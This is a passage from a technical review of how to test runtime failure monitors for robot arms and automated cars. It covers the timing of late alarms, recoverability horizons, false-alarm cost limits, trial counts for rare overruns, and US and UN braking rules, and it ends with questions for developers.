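*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) looks for the last moment when a fallback still works, using a robot arm that carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. The fallback is an emergency stop, and if it comes too late the object falls off. The test repeats a run in which the object fell, but stops the arm halfway between the start and the fall. If the object stays on the tray, the next repetition uses a later stop, and otherwise an earlier one. For a fall after 0.86 seconds, with 30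 images per second, about five repetitions find the last useful stop to within one image.

Researchers used this method in simulation and on a real robot arm, where somebody had to reset the scene before each repetition. A carmaker could do the same on a track with a foam obstacle, starting to brake at a different distance from it on each approach.

PREFAIL's monitor tracks how the object moves relative to the tray. In the real-world tests, the best version had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.99. PREFAIL counts an alarm that comes too late for a stop to help as a type of false alarm, which lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged. A monitor that was late for half of all failures could therefore still have a recall of 1.0. Tests of safety monitors should count a late alarm as a missed hazard.

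Shangguan and colleagues also divide the time of each correct alarm by the time of the last useful stop. This ratio averaged 0.93. They prefer values close to 1 because the arm then works at full speed for longer. For a car with 1.17 seconds available, a ratio of 0.93 would leave only 0.08 seconds, less than the margin assumed earlier.

CheckVLA's monitor supervises a simulated household robot, which carries out up to 50 actions in a row without its driving model looking at new images. The monitor predicts what the cameras should see if the actions are working, and raises an alarm when the difference persists. The robot then replans its remaining actions, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Liu and colleagues define the irreversibility time as the earliest time after which none of the repairs they tested can save the task. An alarm is timely only if it comes after the problem starts and

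alarm time + repair latency < irreversibility time

The car's equivalent of the repair latency is the 0.35 seconds for communication and brake build-up. An alarm 0.90 seconds after the object becomes detectable would be late, because full braking would begin at 1.25 seconds and it has to begin by 1.17 seconds.

CheckVLA gave a timely alarm for 77.9% of failures, with false alarms in 4.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. But a single repair per run prevented only 16.9% of failures, and caused 2.8% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail. Counting timely alarms alone would have greatly overstated the system's effectiveness. The main experiments gave every repair the same delay, so they do not show how an occasional slow repair would affect the results.

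### Trying different responses from the same moment

PREFAIL's search works only if every stop after the last useful one fails. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by testing saved moments throughout a run.

They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a simulated robot arm for 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the model. They later restored these states and let the arm either carry on as before or make a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released anything it was gripping and backed away before the model resumed control. This produced 128,340 continuations, or branches, most of which included small random disturbances to the arm's movements.

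A saved state counts as recoverable if at least one response has an estimated success rate of 50% or more. Because a few branches give only a rough estimate, the researchers cautiously use the lower quartile of the success rates that are plausible given the results. To meet the threshold, a response must succeed in at least three of four branches, or ten of 16. The last recoverable state in a run is its recoverability horizon, which serves as the last safe moment.

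On a set of deliberately varied tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures had a recoverable state if the arm just continued. Allowing the scripted recovery as well raised that number to 34 and moved the typical horizon from step 44 to step 64 of a 220-step episode. In the other 32 failures, neither response was likely enough to work from any saved state, so a better monitor would have made little difference without a better fallback.

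The scripted recovery did not always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable whichever response was used. When the researchers made OpenVLA-OFT's movements much less precise, the scripted recovery reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. A fallback therefore needs testing with the system it is meant to rescue.

In a closer study of 20 failures, the chance of a successful recovery fell and then rose again in eight. PREFAIL's search could settle on the wrong moment in such cases. A car's chance of recovery can change in the same way when a lorry blocks the next lane for a second, because the car can't swerve until the lane clears.

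Engineers should compare a monitor's late alarms with those of a random alarm on the same runs. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random time came after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the horizon was usually early. All 262 failures were timeouts at step 220, so a program that only counted steps could perfectly separate failed runs from successful ones. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, one monitor's score on this task fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

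The method also depends on restoring each state exactly. In 3,000 test replays, the arm repeated its recorded movements without deviation, but a stricter test showed that some branches had received the wrong camera noise. The researchers corrected this and reran those branches. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) reports three restoration errors in LIBERO, the simulator that RESCUE's tasks come from. It also reports that a robot's recovery from manipulated camera images depended strongly on how soon the response began.

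*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that real machines cannot return to an arbitrary earlier state, so they have to rely on learned monitors or outside supervision. Its experiments also suggest that a monitor should not simply ask a vision-language model whether a situation is still recoverable. The model's direct answers had almost no predictive value, but a simple classifier using its internal features did much better.

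### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculate whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile, which is the expected-loss rule applied to a whole workload. The response here is to stop the arm, reset the task and start again. Compared with never intervening, this lowers the average cost of completing a task only if the false-alarm rate, measured on runs that would have succeeded, is below

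f* = p/(1 − p) × r c (T − t) / (1 + c(s − S) + N)

All costs are in units of one reset. The values in the table are for OpenVLA-OFT with a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.137 |
| r | Share of failures that trigger an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
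| t | Average time of an alarm in a failed run | Step 133 |
| s | Average time of a false alarm | Step 62 |
| S | Average length of the falsely stopped runs if left alone | 116 steps |
| N | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.297 |

Stopping a failed run at step 133 instead of step 220 saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets. The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, so it saves an average of 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm requires one reset and a new attempt, equivalent to 1.297 resets in total, but saves 0.056 resets by cutting 54 steps from the stopped run, for a net loss of 1.24. Successful runs are 6.3 times as common as failures, so false alarms cancel out the monitor's savings when their rate reaches 0.079/(1.24 × 6.3), or about 1.0%.

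The researchers set the monitor's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. Using the monitor therefore added about 0.08 resets per completed task.

For an ideal detector that catches every failure at the first step (r = 1 and t = 0), the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be 2.9%, with the other values unchanged. Across both models and different assumptions about the false alarms, this limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

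None of the four types of monitor in the study demonstrably reduced the time lost on the two main sets of tasks, although conventional measures of detection and timing favoured them in 61 of 75 comparisons. Responding with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the added time by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. One monitor slightly reduced the time lost in a set where 34% of runs failed, because more failures gave it more chances to save time.

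The limit of 2.0% to 3.3% need not apply to driving. In these experiments, a failure wasted only time, and a reset cost ten times as much as a typical successful run. In a car, a missed hazard can kill someone, while a needless stop is usually much less serious. With the losses assumed earlier, 100 for a miss and 5 for a needless stop, the limit compared with driving on becomes

f* = p/(1 − p) × r × 100/5

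Here p is the share of cases that are real hazards, and r is the share of hazards that the monitor catches in time. If 1 in 200 unidentified objects is a hazard (p = 0.5%) and r is 90%, false alarms are acceptable for up to 9% of harmless objects. If 1 in 5 is a hazard (p = 20%), that limit rises far above 100%, so even braking for every object would be better than driving on.

The limit can also be much lower than RESCUE's. If the monitor judges every image in ordinary driving, and only 1 in 100,000 requires braking, the limit is 0.018%, or about six false alarms an hour at ten images a second. A developer who quotes a false-alarm rate therefore has to state whether it is per image, per object or per trip.

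### How many trials a rare overrun needs

Suppose a developer claims that the monitor overruns its 0.50 seconds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no overrun in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at 2,995 trials, so about 3,000 trials without an overrun support the claim at 95% confidence. If one overrun occurs, the developer needs more trials in total.

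| Claimed overrun rate | Trials needed with no overrun | Trials needed with one overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The developer should set the number of trials before testing starts. Adding trials after each overrun until the results look good enough would make the claim seem better supported than it is. If engineers change the software after an overrun, the earlier trials no longer apply to the system and the count starts again.

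At ten checks a second, a car completes 3,000 checks in five minutes, but they are not independent because most come from the same street, with the same traffic and processor temperature. If conditions take about ten seconds to change, 3,000 independent trials require more than eight hours of driving. On a track where each approach to an obstacle takes two minutes, the same number of trials requires 100 hours.

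RESCUE shows how much related trials can affect a confidence interval. Its task variations all derive from ten basic tasks. When the researchers treated every episode as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the extra resets due to the monitor was 0.03 to 0.14. When they allowed for the similarity between versions of the same task, the upper end doubled to 0.28.

The trials must also resemble the situations in which the deadline matters. Three thousand checks on an empty road are weak evidence that the monitor will act in time at a crowded junction, where the software has more to process. A developer can test each setting and make a separate claim about it.

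### What standards and vehicle rules require

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, specifies the result a new car must achieve. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Testing for contact covers the whole chain from the sensors to the brakes, because at 62 mph the car travels another 2.8 m for each 0.1 seconds of delay in braking. But the rule concerns vehicles and pedestrians, so a car that passes may still respond too late to an unfamiliar object.

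Large carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule, but on 24 November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The change is still a proposal, despite the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. It also includes a procedure to verify that the system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. A lawsuit by carmakers against the rule is pending, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

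Another US proposal would leave the monitor's time out of the measurement. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting the car brake standard to also suit vehicles without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that such a vehicle's stopping distance would be measured from when its driving system transmits the electronic brake command. A vehicle that took five seconds to decide to brake would have the same official stopping distance as one that took half a second. This is reasonable for a test of the brakes, but a developer cannot use the result as evidence that the vehicle stops in time.

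UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, leaves more to the developer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, list it among the approaches that set broad goals and rely on a structured safety case. In a safety case, the developer makes claims, provides evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claims. The developer must therefore propose and justify the monitor's deadline. A developer who relies on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, should likewise show where the deadline comes from.

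UN Regulation No. 157 includes times that an assessor can check, such as the 10 seconds a lane-keeping system normally gives the driver to take over. Under the proposed change described earlier, these times would no longer apply to systems approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Questions for the developer

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend listing defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some contradict the claim directly, such as a recorded overrun of the 0.50 seconds. Others weaken the evidence, such as a test on a faster computer than the one in the car. An assessor can look for both kinds with these questions:

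- For which speeds, hazards and fallback does the deadline hold, and how did you find the last safe moment?
- At which events did you start and stop the clock, and does the time include the sensor and the brakes?
- What was the longest latency on the production computer under full load, and how slow was the slowest 1 in 1,000?
- How many independent trials support the overrun rate, and how many of them took place in busy scenes?
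- What does the car do when no verdict arrives, and what happened when you shut the monitor down during a hazard?
- How much added delay could the car tolerate before it hit something, and does this match the margin you calculated?
- Did you count late alarms as missed hazards?
- In how many of the replayed hazards did the fallback prevent the harm, and how often did it cause harm in a run that would have been safe?
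- What is the false-alarm rate on new data, what counts as one case, and which losses make that rate acceptable?
- Which editions of the standards and which rules now in force does the safety case use?
- What have you changed in the software, the hardware or the area of operation since these tests?
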